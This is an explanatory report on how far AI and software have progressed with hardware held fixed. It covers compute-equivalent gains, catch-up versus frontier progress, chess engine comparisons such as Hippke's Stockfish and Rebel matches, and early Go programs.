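# Historical evidence of AI and software progress with hardware held fixed

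## What "hardware held fixed" means and how software progress is measured

Computer programs improve because the machines that run them get faster and because people write better software. In artificial intelligence (AI), both have happened together for decades, as developers bought more and faster chips and found better ways to use them. A new system therefore usually has both better hardware and better software than an old one, and you cannot tell from its better performance alone which was responsible. The distinction matters most if one kind of progress stops. If the supply of chips or electricity stopped growing, for example, the question would be how much AI could still improve through software alone.

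Nobody has run that experiment on the whole field. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, describes the resulting difficulty. People want to know about a future in which total compute stays constant, but the available data cover narrower questions about the past. Exactly what each piece of past evidence kept constant therefore matters.

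Compute means the amount of calculation used. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications, or in time on a stated machine. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, set out the chain from money to results in two steps. An investment of *i* dollars buys a compute budget *b*, and that budget yields a performance *p*:

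b = f_h(i)  and  p = f_a(b)

Better or cheaper chips change the first function, f_h, while better software changes the second, f_a. Comparing an old f_a with a new one at the same *b* isolates the effect of software. But an AI system uses compute at several stages of its development and use, and "the same *b*" can refer to the compute used at any of them.

### Run-time hardware, training compute and research compute

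If two chess programs, one written in 2000 and one in 2025, play a match on the same laptop with a minute per move, the comparison fixes the run-time hardware, which is the machine that runs the finished programs. It doesn't fix what went into making them, and the newer program's developers may have used years of server time to tune it.

Modern AI models are neural networks, which get their abilities from training, a long calculation that adjusts the network's internal numbers to improve its outputs. Suppose two teams each receive 10^21 FLOP to train one language model, and one follows a recipe from 2018 while the other follows a current one. Because training compute is equal, any difference in the results comes from the recipe (including the data, if the teams chose their own). But the compute used to develop each recipe is not held fixed. The current recipe may rest on thousands of earlier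 trial runs that are not counted in the 10^21 FLOP.

Those trial runs use research compute, which is the compute developers use for experiments and tests while they look for better methods. If a laboratory's chips can handle twenty trial runs a month and it doubles its staff without buying more chips, it has twice as many ideas to test but can still run only twenty trials a month. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, describes the same two inputs, with researchers supplying the ideas and code and research compute running the tests. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, likewise treats the compute used to develop an innovation as separate from the compute used in the final training run.

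Most historical evidence comes from comparisons that hold either run-time hardware or training compute fixed. A compute cap is any limit that stops the total compute available to developers from growing, so it covers training, experiments and serving users together. It could result from a chip shortage, a lack of power stations or a treaty. Developers under a cap could still shift chips between these uses, but a larger training run would leave fewer chips for experiments or for serving users.

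A match between software from 2000 and 2025 on the same laptop can show that the software improved a great deal, but not that it would have improved as much if programmers had been limited to the computers of 2000 for their own work. This is the main reason to read the historical record with caution. Past rates of progress apply to a world with capped compute only to the extent that finding better methods didn't depend on growing compute, and how much it did is disputed.

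### Algorithmic progress and the compute-equivalent gain

Algorithmic progress is improvement in what a given amount of compute achieves. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) defined it similarly, as "better performance per fixed amount of computing hardware", when it released Katja Grace's report *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*. In machine learning, the term usually covers better training data as well as better algorithms. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from the research group Epoch AI, therefore calls the term a bit of a misnomer and prefers "software progress", though the older name remains in use.

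Performance comes in many units: rating points, percentages, minutes to solve a problem. A gain of ten percentage points on a mathematics test and a gain of ten points on a vocabulary test have no obvious exchange rate. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, therefore translate improvements into compute. Their unit is the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which the old method's compute would have to rise to match the new method. They calculate it in four steps:

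1. Train a model with compute C and without the improvement, and record its performance p.
2. Train a model with the same compute C and with the improvement, and record its performance p*.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that the old method would need to reach p*.
4. Divide: the gain is C′/C.

If the old method would need five times as much compute to match the new one, the gain is 5. Both methods have to use their compute as well as they can, for example by balancing network size against the amount of data. Otherwise the comparison partly measures poor setup of the old method.

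Step 3 is difficult because it requires estimating how an old method would have performed with an amount of compute that perhaps nobody ever gave it. Davidson and colleagues worked from published results and often could only get a lower bound. If a small model with the improvement beats a model without it that used ten times the compute, the gain is at least a factor of 10, and possibly much more.

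One can also make the comparison in the other direction, by cutting the new method's compute until it only just matches the old method's result. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) describes an algorithm as twice as good if it achieves the same result with half the compute. The two directions give the same number when an improvement is equivalent to multiplying compute by the same factor at every compute budget. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that this factor varies with the budget for some improvements. A compute-equivalent gain for one of these means little without the amount of compute at which it applies.

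The size of a gain also depends on the task. Teaching a language model to use a calculator might help as much as a hundredfold increase in compute on arithmetic, but not help on translation. Davidson and colleagues warn that a gain of 5 on one benchmark (a standard test for comparing systems) may be less useful overall than five times the training compute, because extra training compute tends to improve performance on all kinds of tasks.

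To compare gains over different periods, one converts them into rates. Suppose the total gain is F over T years. If progress was steady, the gain after t years was F^(t/T). Setting t to one year gives the annual factor, and setting the gain equal to 2 and solving for t gives the doubling time:

annual factor = F^(1/T)

doubling time = T × ln 2 / ln F

In an invented example, a model in 2020 needs 9 × 10^21 FLOP of training to reach a certain score, and a new recipe in 2024 reaches the same score with 2.5 × 10^20 FLOP. The gain F is 36 and T is 4 years, so the annual factor is 36^(1/4), or about 2.45. The doubling time is 4 × 0.693 / 3.584, or about 0.77 years, which means the compute needed for that score halved every nine months or so.

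Both formulas average progress over the whole interval. One discovery in 2021 worth a factor of 36, followed by three years without progress, would give the same annual factor of 2.45. Annualising can also mislead when the interval is short. A twofold gain between two models released a month apart becomes an annual factor of 2^12, or 4,096.

Researchers often multiply the gain by the physical compute and call the product effective compute. If training compute grows fourfold a year and algorithmic progress adds a factor of three, effective compute grows twelvefold. Without the growth in physical compute, it would grow threefold, which on a logarithmic scale is about 44% of the former pace (ln 3 / ln 12). This is the simplest answer to the opening question, but it assumes that the factor of three would survive the cap. It also combines every kind of improvement into one number. Epoch AI based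 *GATE* (2025), its model of the economics of AI automation, on effective compute, and lists among the model's limitations that this "reduces algorithmic progress to a single dimension" and misses differences between scales of computation.

### Catch-up progress and frontier progress

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of algorithmic progress. Catch-up progress is the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a capability level that someone has already reached. Frontier progress is the rise over time in the best capability anyone has reached. The part of frontier progress that comes from better software matters most for the effect of a compute cap.

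If last year's best result takes a tenth as much compute today, today's best result need not have improved by a corresponding amount. A curve of capability against compute shows why. Suppose an exam is scored out of 100, and every tenfold increase in training compute halves the number of wrong answers. Suppose also that there are two rounds of software improvement, each with a compute-equivalent gain of 10 at every budget.

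| Training compute (units) | Score, original method | Score after one tenfold gain | Score after two tenfold gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 80 | 90 |
| 10 | 80 | 90 | 95 |
| 100 | 90 | 95 | 97.5 |
| 1,000 | 95 | 97.5 | 98.75 |

Each column is the same curve shifted left by another factor of ten, so the number of units needed to score 90 falls from 100 to 10 and then to 1. Suppose a cap limits every developer to 1,000 units. The best score rises from 95 to 97.5 and then to 98.75, a gain of 2.5 points in the first round and half that in the second. The smallest developer, with one unit, gains 20 points and then 10.

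Pilz and colleagues call the leftward movement the access effect and the upward movement the performance effect. A performance ceiling or rapidly diminishing returns would weaken the performance effect but not change the access effect.

How much frontier progress appears to slow depends on the scale. If we count wrong answers instead of right ones, the frontier goes from 5 to 2.5 to 1.25, halving every round, so progress hardly appears to slow. Epoch AI draws its version of the curve as a straight line, on a scale where multiplying compute by the same factor always adds the same amount of capability. On that scale, a steady leftward shift of the line raises the best result by equal steps. A claim that frontier progress is slower or faster than catch-up progress therefore needs a stated scale, ideally one that tracks something people care about.

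The curve can also change shape, with its lower part moving while the top stays in place. Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model, can have this effect. It can reproduce an existing level of ability with much less compute, but the stronger model has to exist first. Epoch AI notes that for a developer whose largest training run so far used 10^25 FLOP, distillation shifts the curve to the left without giving access to higher capabilities at 10^25 FLOP. Scher adds that companies also catch up quickly because once one has shown that something is possible, others know it is worth trying and may learn how it was done.

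On the other hand, if extra compute improves performance very little at the frontier, matching a modest software improvement there with compute alone could take an enormous amount, so the improvement's compute-equivalent gain would be very large. Scher raises this possibility but is unsure how steeply returns diminish on practical tasks.

Catch-up progress can be measured with just a release date, a test score and an estimate of training compute. Software's contribution at the frontier is much harder to measure because it requires a counterfactual. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) defines effective compute through a hypothetical in which someone scaled up the models of 2012, with more compute, parameters and data but "nothing more clever than that", until they reached the abilities of 2018. Nobody did this, and Scher points out that if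 somebody had, the later comparison would measure catch-up. Researchers usually work around this by training a family of small models with the old methods at several compute budgets, fitting a curve (a "scaling law") and extending it upwards, so the accuracy of the result depends on the extrapolation.

### Elo ratings and pretraining loss

Studies of chess and Go programs mostly report strength as an Elo rating, a scale in which the gap between two players predicts the score between them. In the usual formula, a player rated D points above an opponent has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)) per game, with a draw counting as half a point. The expected score is about 64% for a 100-point lead, 76% for 200 and 91% for 400. Only rating differences are meaningful, so a rating of 3,000 on one list need not represent the same strength as 3,000 on another. Converting an Elo gain into a compute-equivalent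 gain requires knowing how many Elo points the old program gains from extra compute. If each doubling of its thinking time adds 60 points, a 180-point improvement equals three doublings, or a compute-equivalent gain of 8.

A common measure for language models is pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, a word or piece of a word. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene 2026) defines the surprisal of the token that actually comes next as −log2 of its probability, and the loss as the average surprisal. A token given a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits, and one given 1/4 has a surprisal of 2 bits, so a lower loss is better. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, uses perplexity, which carries the same information. A loss of 3 bits is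 a perplexity of 2^3, or 8, as if the model were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. The loss never reaches zero, because no reader can predict every word.

Losses are comparable only on the same text, which the models must not have trained on. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, use losses that OpenAI measured by testing its models on one fixed set of its own code. Comparison between companies is harder, partly because developers split text into tokens differently, as Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Pretraining loss also measures only the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write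 code, so a software improvement confined to that stage does not change the pretraining loss.

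## Old and new chess engines on the same machine

Chess provides some of the clearest evidence on software progress with run-time hardware held fixed. Old chess programs (engines) still run on modern computers, and a match between two engines has an unambiguous result. An engine looks ahead through possible sequences of moves and estimates which side is better off at the end of each. Doubling the computer's speed helps it about as much as doubling its thinking time, so an experimenter can imitate a slow machine by giving the engine less time or by limiting how many positions (called nodes) it may search per move.

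### Christiano's swap design

In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2021) offered up to $10,000 for an experiment that would measure how much of chess engines' progress came from better software, from bigger computers, and from software better adapted to bigger computers. Public ratings give a fair idea of the contributions of software and hardware, but they don't show how much of the software's contribution comes from adaptation.

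The design compares two engines from very different years, each close to the best of its time. The old engine first plays on the old hardware, and the experimenter cuts the new engine's compute until the two play equally well. Then the new engine plays on the new hardware, and the experimenter raises the old engine's compute until they are again equal. In Christiano's hypothetical figures, the new engine might need only 1% of the old hardware, a factor of 100, while the old engine might need 10,000 times the new hardware. The factor of 100 would measure improvement at the task the old programmers were working on, though it would be too low if people had since stopped writing engines for slow machines. The factor of 10,000 would also include adaptation to faster hardware, since a programmer in 1995 had little reason to care how an engine would play with a thousand times more compute.

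Christiano also asked for three controls. The new engine should get no more memory than the old machine had. The comparison should leave out opening books (databases of good first moves) and endgame tables (databases of solved positions with few pieces) if building them took more compute than the old programmers had available. It should also include a third engine as a check, in case one engine's style happens to give it an advantage against the other.

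### Hippke's experiments

In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke (2020) tested how Stockfish 8, a 2016 version of a leading open-source engine, plays on slower and slower hardware. Hippke simulated 10,000 matches between Stockfish 8, slowed-down copies of it and several older engines, varying the number of nodes Stockfish 8 could search. Hippke then used old benchmarks to match each node limit to a processor speed, and each speed to an approximate year.

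Stockfish 8's rating fell to 2,850 Elo, Garry Kasparov's level in 1997, when the engine was limited to 68 million instructions per second. A 100 MHz Intel 486-DX4, a desktop processor introduced in 1994, runs about 70 million. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov in 1997, had 30 processors and 480 special-purpose chess chips. Hippke estimates that the compute figures are off by perhaps 20%, and certainly by less than 50%, and that the dates are off by up to two years. These errors are small compared with a software advantage of two to three orders of magnitude.

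After Christiano's post, Hippke's *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021) tested Stockfish 3, from 2013, against Stockfish 13, from 2021, in sets of 100 rounds with default settings and at most about 30 seconds a game. Stockfish 3 needed 32 times as much compute to match Stockfish 13, with an uncertainty range of 30 to 35. Over the same eight years, Stockfish's speed on a good processor costing under $1,000 rose about 8 times, from 10 to 78 million nodes per second. With 8 times the compute, Stockfish 3 gained 189 Elo points. Hippke also slowed Stockfish 13 until it only matched Stockfish 3. The two were equal when Stockfish 13 searched 0.375 million nodes per move and Stockfish 3 searched 10 million, a factor of 27, though this result comes from only ten games.

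The older engine was Rebel 6, from one of the strongest engine families of the 1980s and 1990s. Hippke first ran a thousand games overnight, but Stockfish won every one, so the results did not show how large the gap was. The gap can be measured by slowing Stockfish down or by playing more games. Stockfish 13 was roughly level with Rebel when Stockfish searched 20,000 nodes per move and Rebel searched 16 million, 800 times as many. In 1,911 games with equal time on a rented server, Rebel drew 18 and lost the rest, which corresponds to a gap of 941 Elo points, give or take 63. Hippke takes Stockfish 13's rating under these conditions as 3,630, which puts Rebel at 2,689 on a modern machine, compared with 2,415 on a 90 MHz Pentium from 1994. Modern hardware therefore accounted for 274 of the 1,215 points between Rebel on the Pentium and Stockfish 13, or 23%.

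The estimate that Rebel gained 274 points from hardware is uncertain. The margin of error alone gives a range of 211 to 337, and the estimate depends on aligning ratings from different sources. Elsewhere in the same post, Hippke gives Stockfish 13 a rating of 3,544, which would reduce Rebel's gain from hardware to 188 points. Hardware's share could be anywhere from about a sixth to a little over a quarter.

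### Turning 32 and 800 into annual rates

A 32-fold improvement over eight years is a factor of 1.54 a year, or a doubling every 1.6 years. An 800-fold improvement over roughly 25 years is a factor of only 1.31 a year, or a doubling every 2.6 years. Affordable processors improved eightfold between 2013 and 2021, or by a factor of 1.30 a year.

Software progress may have been faster in the 2010s. If compute-equivalent gains from successive periods could be multiplied together, a factor of 32 since 2013 would leave a factor of 25 for the 17 years before, or 1.21 a year. But Hippke also measured the two figures differently, getting the 32 by speeding up the old engine and the 800 by slowing down the new one.

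The direction hardly matters for the two Stockfish versions, as the factor of 27 suggests, but it matters a lot for Rebel, which makes poor use of extra compute. Hippke estimates that the server gave Rebel about 200 times the compute it had on the old Pentium, which is 7.6 doublings, so each doubling added about 36 Elo points. At that rate, closing the remaining gap of 941 points would take another 26 doublings, or about 80 million times the compute. The estimate of 200 looks too high, because the stated speed of 1.5 million nodes per second and time limit of about 2.1 seconds a move imply a boost of only about 35 times. With that smaller boost, Rebel would still need about 200,000 times the compute to catch up, and more if its returns kept diminishing.

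Over 25 years, those factors average 2.07 and 1.63 a year. The same two engines therefore give an annual rate of 1.3, 1.6 or 2.1, depending on which engine one adjusts and how far one trusts the extrapolation. None of these is the "true" rate. The factor of 800 measures how much less compute today's software needs to match the old level of play. The old software would need far more than 800 times as much compute to reach today's level, and might not reach it with any amount.

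The 800 counts nodes, not arithmetic operations. Engines do different amounts of work at each node, so two engines with the same node budget don't necessarily use the same compute.

### Dividing the credit

In 2010, Robert Hyatt, the programmer of the engine Crafty, made one of the more careful attempts to measure how much of the progress in chess engines came from software. Writing as "bob" in the forum post *Final results*, he reported playing the 1995 and 2010 versions of Crafty on the same hardware, against the same opponents and from the same positions, with 30,000 games in each run. The newer version was 360 Elo points stronger.

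To estimate the effect of hardware, Hyatt compared a 1995 Pentium, which searched 20,000 nodes per second, with a six-core processor from 2010. Six cores don't search six times as fast as one because they duplicate some work, so Hyatt counted them as 4.5, which gave 22.5 million nodes per second. That is a little over 1,000 times the old speed, or about ten doublings. Halving the old Crafty's time lowered its rating by 76 points, and halving it again lowered it by another 88. At about 80 points per doubling, hardware had contributed about 800 points, twice as much as software.

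Hyatt did not put much trust in either the 360 points for software or the 800 for hardware, only in their ratio. The ratio is also open to doubt, because it extends the effect of two halvings to ten doublings, where returns are lower, and because it relies on a single program, Crafty. Another forum member pointed out that the question was about chess engines in general, and that Crafty might have fallen behind. Hyatt agreed that Crafty had been competitive with any engine in 1996 but was by then some 200 to 300 points below the leader, Rybka. Adding those points to the software gain gives 560 to 660, against 800 for hardware.

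Hippke's shares are quite different, with compute credited with 30–50% of the progress from 2013 to 2021 and about 23% over the 25 years since Rebel. The 30–50% range reflects two estimates of how much stronger Stockfish 13 is than Stockfish 3. The difference is 631 points in the Stockfish team's own tests, which play new versions against old ones, and 379 on the CCRL rating list, where each engine meets many different opponents. Hardware's 189 points are 30% of the larger figure and 50% of the smaller. Self-play inflates ratings, perhaps because two versions of one engine evaluate positions similarly, so searching slightly deeper decides more games.

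This calculation seems to have a problem. The Stockfish project's tests run both versions on the same machine, and Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* describes the CCRL list as giving every engine hardware and time equivalent to one reference machine. If so, 379 and 631 measure the software gain alone, and hardware's 189 points must be added to get the total. Hardware's share is then 189 out of 568, or a third, on the CCRL figures and 23% on Stockfish's own. That is close to the 23% for Rebel, where the 1,215 points include both hardware and software. Hippke attributed the apparent fall from 50% to 23% to diminishing returns to compute, but most of it may come from dividing by different totals.

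Extra compute does have diminishing returns, however. In the discussion under Christiano's post, Hippke reports that doubling compute adds about 300 Elo points when an engine has very little, around 70 in the range where engines usually operate, and about 30 after some ten doublings. Grace describes similar results from the 1970s, when Ken Thompson, who built the chess machine Belle, made it play copies of itself that searched to different depths. Each extra level added about 200 points between ratings of 1,400 and 2,000, and less above that. Hardware will therefore appear to account for more of the progress in a period when engines were weak than in one when they were strong, even if computers and programs improved at the same pace in both.

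The order in which one makes the two upgrades matters as well. Four ratings are needed to see this, and Hippke's experiments roughly supply them:

| | PC of the mid-1990s | Modern computer |
|---|---|---|
| Rebel 6 | 2,415 | 2,689 |
| Stockfish | about 3,000 | 3,630 |

Upgrading the computer first adds 274 points from hardware and then 941 from software, so software accounts for 77% of the gain. Upgrading the engine first adds about 585 points from software and then 630 from hardware, so software accounts for 48%. The 48% is probably somewhat low, because the figure of 3,000 is for Stockfish 8 rather than the stronger Stockfish 13, and the time limits differ. But the two orders would give software the same share only if the new engine gained exactly as much from a faster computer as the old one did, and there is no reason to expect that.

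### Why a regression credits compute with far more

In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) used a different method and found a very different split between compute and other factors. They collected the ratings and speeds of chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and, for 31 of them, fitted a straight line relating Elo rating to the logarithm of positions searched per second. A tenfold increase in compute was associated with 242 more Elo points. Differences in compute accounted for 88% of the variation in ratings, leaving 12% for everything else, including algorithms.

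The regression in this study compares programs that each ran on the hardware of their own era, and newer programs had both faster computers and better software. Compute is the only explanatory variable, so any gains from software that improved in step with compute are counted as effects of compute.

According to Thompson and colleagues, compute grew by 38% a year and ratings by 37.6 points a year. Suppose software had contributed 20 of those points every year and hardware the other 17.6. All the programs would lie exactly on a line with a slope of about 270 points per tenfold increase in compute. Compute would statistically explain all of the variation in ratings, even though it caused less than half of the progress.

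Thompson and colleagues defend a causal reading by arguing that engineers have shown by experiment that more compute improves performance, and that organisations would not otherwise have paid so much for it. This is good evidence that compute helps, but it doesn't establish how much of a 60-year trend compute caused.

The Swedish rating list has a small example of the same difficulty. Its top rating jumped in 2008, when the organisers moved to faster computers just as a new engine, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* attributes the jump partly to the new hardware and partly to software. The average program on the list gained 120 points from the change of machine, so the two effects can be separated in this case, but a regression over many years of such data has no comparable check.

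The regression's result also depends on the period it covers. The data start in 1957, when programs were weak and each doubling of speed added a lot of strength, and include the years when teams built increasingly expensive chess machines. Hardware cost peaked with Deep Blue and then fell. Deep Blue searched 200 million positions per second in the 1990s. Stockfish's developers report a little over 500 million for their engine on the highest-end hardware of 2026. The two position counts aren't perfectly comparable, and human and computer ratings don't share one scale, but a 2.5-fold increase in search speed cannot account for the hundreds of Elo points between Deep Blue and Stockfish.

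The methods also differ in how they count the changes that let software use faster hardware. Thompson and colleagues write that their estimate for computing power implicitly includes "the algorithm changes needed to harness it". When Hippke speeds up an old engine that can't use the extra speed well, the same changes count as software. These changes are Christiano's third factor, and much of the gap between 12% and 77% comes from counting them differently.

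### What changed inside the engines

The largest software gains came from searching fewer moves. A typical chess position has 30 to 40 legal moves, so an engine that examined every sequence of ten half-moves would have to search about 36^10 positions, or 3.7 × 10^15.

An old technique called alpha-beta pruning avoids most of them without changing the answer. Suppose the engine has found a move that secures an advantage of 3 units. It then tries a second move, and the first reply it checks limits the advantage to 2. It can drop the second move without checking the other replies, since they can only make that move worse. Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* explains that in the best case this reduces the work to the square root of the full search, as if there were 6 moves per position instead of 36. Searching ten half-moves ahead then takes 6^10, or about 60 million, positions.

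Later methods accept some risk of error. With late move reductions, the engine ranks moves using a shallower search, then searches the first few to full depth and the rest less deeply. With null-move pruning, it lets the opponent move twice in a row. If its own position is still winning, it stops searching that position, on the assumption that a normal move would win too. This fails in the rare positions where having to move is a disadvantage, so engines try to detect them. According to Regan, such methods bring the effective number of moves per position below 2. An engine could then search ten half-moves deep by examining about a thousand positions.

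These figures are easy to exaggerate. In the forum thread *Hardware vs Software*, which grew out of a 2008 dispute, one member calculated that reducing the effective number of moves per position from 4 to 2 makes a search of 20 half-moves a million times faster. Another, Uri Blass, replied that an engine that prunes more plays worse at the same depth. Because the millionfold figure reflects a gain in search depth rather than playing strength, the factors of 32 and 800 from actual games are much better measures.

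Engines also became better at judging a position. For decades they added up points: 100 for a pawn, 300 to 350 for a knight or bishop, and about 500 for a rook, with adjustments for things like king safety. Programmers chose what to count, and later set the point values by playing huge numbers of test games. In September 2020, Stockfish 12 introduced a small neural network for this job, designed to run quickly on an ordinary processor. Stockfish 16 dropped the hand-written evaluation altogether in 2023, according to the Chessprogramming Wiki.

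The ratings in the Computer Chess Index (2026) suggest how much the network improved Stockfish. Between Stockfish 11 and 12, the rating rose by 168 points at a short time limit, 105 at a long one and 90 at a very long one. Stockfish 13 also has such a network, so Hippke's figures of 32 and 800 include its effect. A comparison on fixed run-time hardware leaves out the compute used to train the network.

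### Stockfish from 2020 to 2026

Stockfish's developers have continued to release stronger versions, and they report how each one performs against an earlier version. The index rates the versions independently, but it dates from March 2026, so it ends with Stockfish 18.

| Version | Released | Official gain over the previous major version | Rating, short time limit | Rating, long | Rating, very long |
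|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | January 2020 | | 3158 | 3383 | 3440 |
| 12 | September 2020 | | 3326 | 3488 | 3530 |
| 14 | July 2021 | | 3409 | 3556 | 3563 |
| 15 | April 2022 | | 3461 | 3605 | 3599 |
| 16 | June 2023 | up to 50 | 3515 | 3607 | 3621 |
| 17 | September 2024 | up to 46 | 3522 | 3617 | 3638 |
| 18 | January 2026 | up to 46 | 3553 | 3627 | 3665 |
| 19 | September 2026 | up to 44 | | | |

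Version 17.1, an interim release in March 2025, gained up to 20 points. Stockfish 18 gave the network direct information about which pieces are under threat and used patterns found during the search to correct its evaluations. Stockfish 19 has a redesigned network and improved training. It wins more than three times as many pairs of games against Stockfish 18 as it loses.

The official gains from version 15 to version 18 total up to 142 points, but the gains in the index are 92 points at the short time limit, 22 at the long one and 66 at the very long one. In SCCT (2026), an amateur tournament in which several engines each played 1,176 games, Stockfish 18 was rated only 3 points above Stockfish 17, with a margin of error of 5. So self-play still inflates the official gains, as Hippke noticed earlier.

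Chess between strong engines mostly ends in draws, so small rating gains do not show that progress has nearly stopped. Stockfish 18 drew 73% of its games in that tournament. Regan shows that if an engine can draw a fraction *d* of its games against any opponent, its expected score is at least *d*/2, which limits how far above it any opponent can be rated. An engine that could draw 73% of its games against a perfect player would score 36.5%, which puts perfect play less than 100 Elo points above it. The real limit is unknown, but engines near the top have few rating points left to gain.

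This ceiling doesn't limit compute-equivalent gains in the same way. Stockfish's developers report that version 17 can analyse games at least six times faster than version 14 at roughly the same quality. The two versions are a little over three years apart, so the annual factor is at least 1.76, higher than Hippke's 1.54 for the years before.

Two other comparisons are less controlled. Regan cites a 2014 match in which an engine on a smartphone easily beat a ten-year-old engine running on hardware fifty times faster. *Software vs hardware* (Uski, 2022) reports an estimate by Vondele, a Stockfish developer, that with a top processor of the time, an analysis would have taken over 4,000 times as long using Stockfish 2 in 2010 as using Stockfish 14.1 in 2022. Vondele attributes a factor of 400 to software and 10 to hardware. Uski doesn't say how Vondele arrived at these figures, so they deserve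 less weight than Hippke's matches.

| Comparison | Years | Compute-equivalent gain | Annual factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafty, 1995 to 2010 (360 points at 80 per doubling) | 15 | about 23 | 1.23 |
| Rebel 6 to Stockfish 13, slowing Stockfish | 25 | 800 | 1.31 |
| Ten-year-old engine against one on a phone | 10 | over 50 | over 1.48 |
| Stockfish 3 to 13 | 8 | 32 | 1.54 |
| Stockfish 2 to 14.1 | 11 | about 400 | 1.72 |
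| Stockfish 14 to 17 | 3.2 | at least 6 | at least 1.76 |

The more recent comparisons have higher rates, but the rates can rise without programmers becoming more productive. As engines get stronger, extra compute adds fewer Elo points, so the same Elo gain from software is equivalent to a larger increase in compute. If doubling compute adds 70 Elo points, a software improvement of 60 points is equivalent to 1.8 times as much compute. If doubling compute adds only 30 points, the same improvement is equivalent to 4 times as much.

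### Are new engines adapted to bigger computers?

The effect of a compute cap on software progress depends partly on how much of the gain comes from adapting engines to larger computers. While computers keep growing, programmers can keep adapting their software to them. If computers stopped growing, programmers could still adapt it to the final size, but this source of progress would then end. An engine's improvement over its predecessor on the predecessor's hardware would therefore be the better guide to progress under a cap.

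In the 2008 forum debate, a participant named Don bet that a programmer sent back in time with today's knowledge couldn't write a significantly better engine, or at least not one that improved on the old engines by more than two years of faster computers would have. Don argued that null-move pruning and late move reductions help only in deep searches, and that large tables of stored positions need memory that old machines lacked. Blass answered that the pruning methods work at every time limit. Blass also cited results from the Swedish list, where Rybka 3 on a single 1.2 GHz processor scored 20–19 and 20–20 against two strong rivals that each had four cores at 2.4 GHz. Another participant, michiguel, credited neither hardware nor software alone and called the progress "a synergistic effect" of the two.

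Hippke's results count against Don's bet. Stockfish 8 reaches a rating of 2,850 on a 486 processor, while Rebel 6 had 2,415 on the faster Pentium, so most of the new methods evidently work on old machines too. But Hippke found that Stockfish 8's lead over the engines of the day narrowed as the hardware got closer to the 386 processors of the 1980s, since a very slow computer can't do much with any algorithm. The four ratings for Rebel and Stockfish fit this pattern, as modern hardware raises Stockfish's rating by more than twice as much as it raises Rebel's.

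The recent Stockfish ratings seem to be evidence against adaptation. From version 11 to version 18, the engine gained 395 points at the short time limit and 225 at the very long one, so the new versions improved most when they had the least compute. This evidence isn't strong, because draws compress rating differences at long time limits. But it does suggest that the developers haven't simply been sacrificing strength at low compute to gain strength at high compute.

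Memory is a more definite constraint. Engines store positions they have evaluated to avoid searching them again. For each processor thread, Stockfish's guidelines recommend 16 megabytes for very fast games and 192 for games of a few minutes. Hippke's test of Stockfish 8 kept memory constant at every speed, which may have been unrealistic for the oldest machines. The Rebel and Stockfish matches used 128 megabytes, which Hippke calls possible but uncommon on computers of the 486 era. The effect on these tests is probably small, since Hippke puts the value of extra memory for Stockfish at only a few Elo points. Endgame tables also have a minor effect. In a test recorded in the Stockfish project's *Useful data*, tables covering all positions with up to six pieces added about 11 points at a time limit of one minute plus 0.6 seconds a move.

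Large neural networks depend much more on their hardware. Leela Chess Zero, an engine built around one, needed about twice the compute of Stockfish 8 to reach 3,000 Elo on a simulated Pentium, and Hippke notes that some old machines couldn't run a large network at all. Stockfish's small network was designed for ordinary processors, but it also benefits from instructions that process many numbers at once, which older chips lack. Someone replying to Uski called the relationship between software and hardware "co-evolution". Part of the work on Stockfish 18 went into adapting the code to modern processor instructions, and that work would bring no benefit on a computer from 1995.

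## Go programs and compute moved from play to training

Comparisons on fixed run-time hardware leave out training compute. This omission matters far more for the strongest Go programs than for Stockfish's small neural network, because those programs do most of their computing during training. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19×19 grid, and each tries to surround more territory than the other.

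### Hand-written knowledge and Monte Carlo tree search

The first Go programs, beginning with Albert Zobrist's in 1970, relied on hand-written knowledge, such as rules for recognising patterns or judging whether a group of stones was safe from capture. Such rules worked well in chess, but a Go position offers roughly 250 moves, compared with 30 to 40 in chess. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that hand-written evaluation failed in Go because influence, territory and the safety of a group depend so much on context.

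Monte Carlo tree search, which reached Go in 2006, replaces most of that judgement with statistics. To evaluate a position, the program plays many quick, largely random games, called playouts, from that position to the end and counts who wins. It stores the results in a tree of moves and uses them to decide where to begin the next playout. Most playouts follow moves that have done well so far, while some test neglected ones. When time runs out, the program plays the move with the most playouts. A faster computer allows more playouts, so these programs benefit from extra speed. On a small 9×9 board, the method soon brought programs to the level of an advanced amateur.

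Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* covers the years when both methods were used, up to 2013. Go programs improved by about one stone a year for three decades, though unevenly. A stone is a unit of handicap worth roughly one amateur rank. In a series of prize matches against strong young players, the handicap that programs needed to win fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year, and at another time didn't change for three years.

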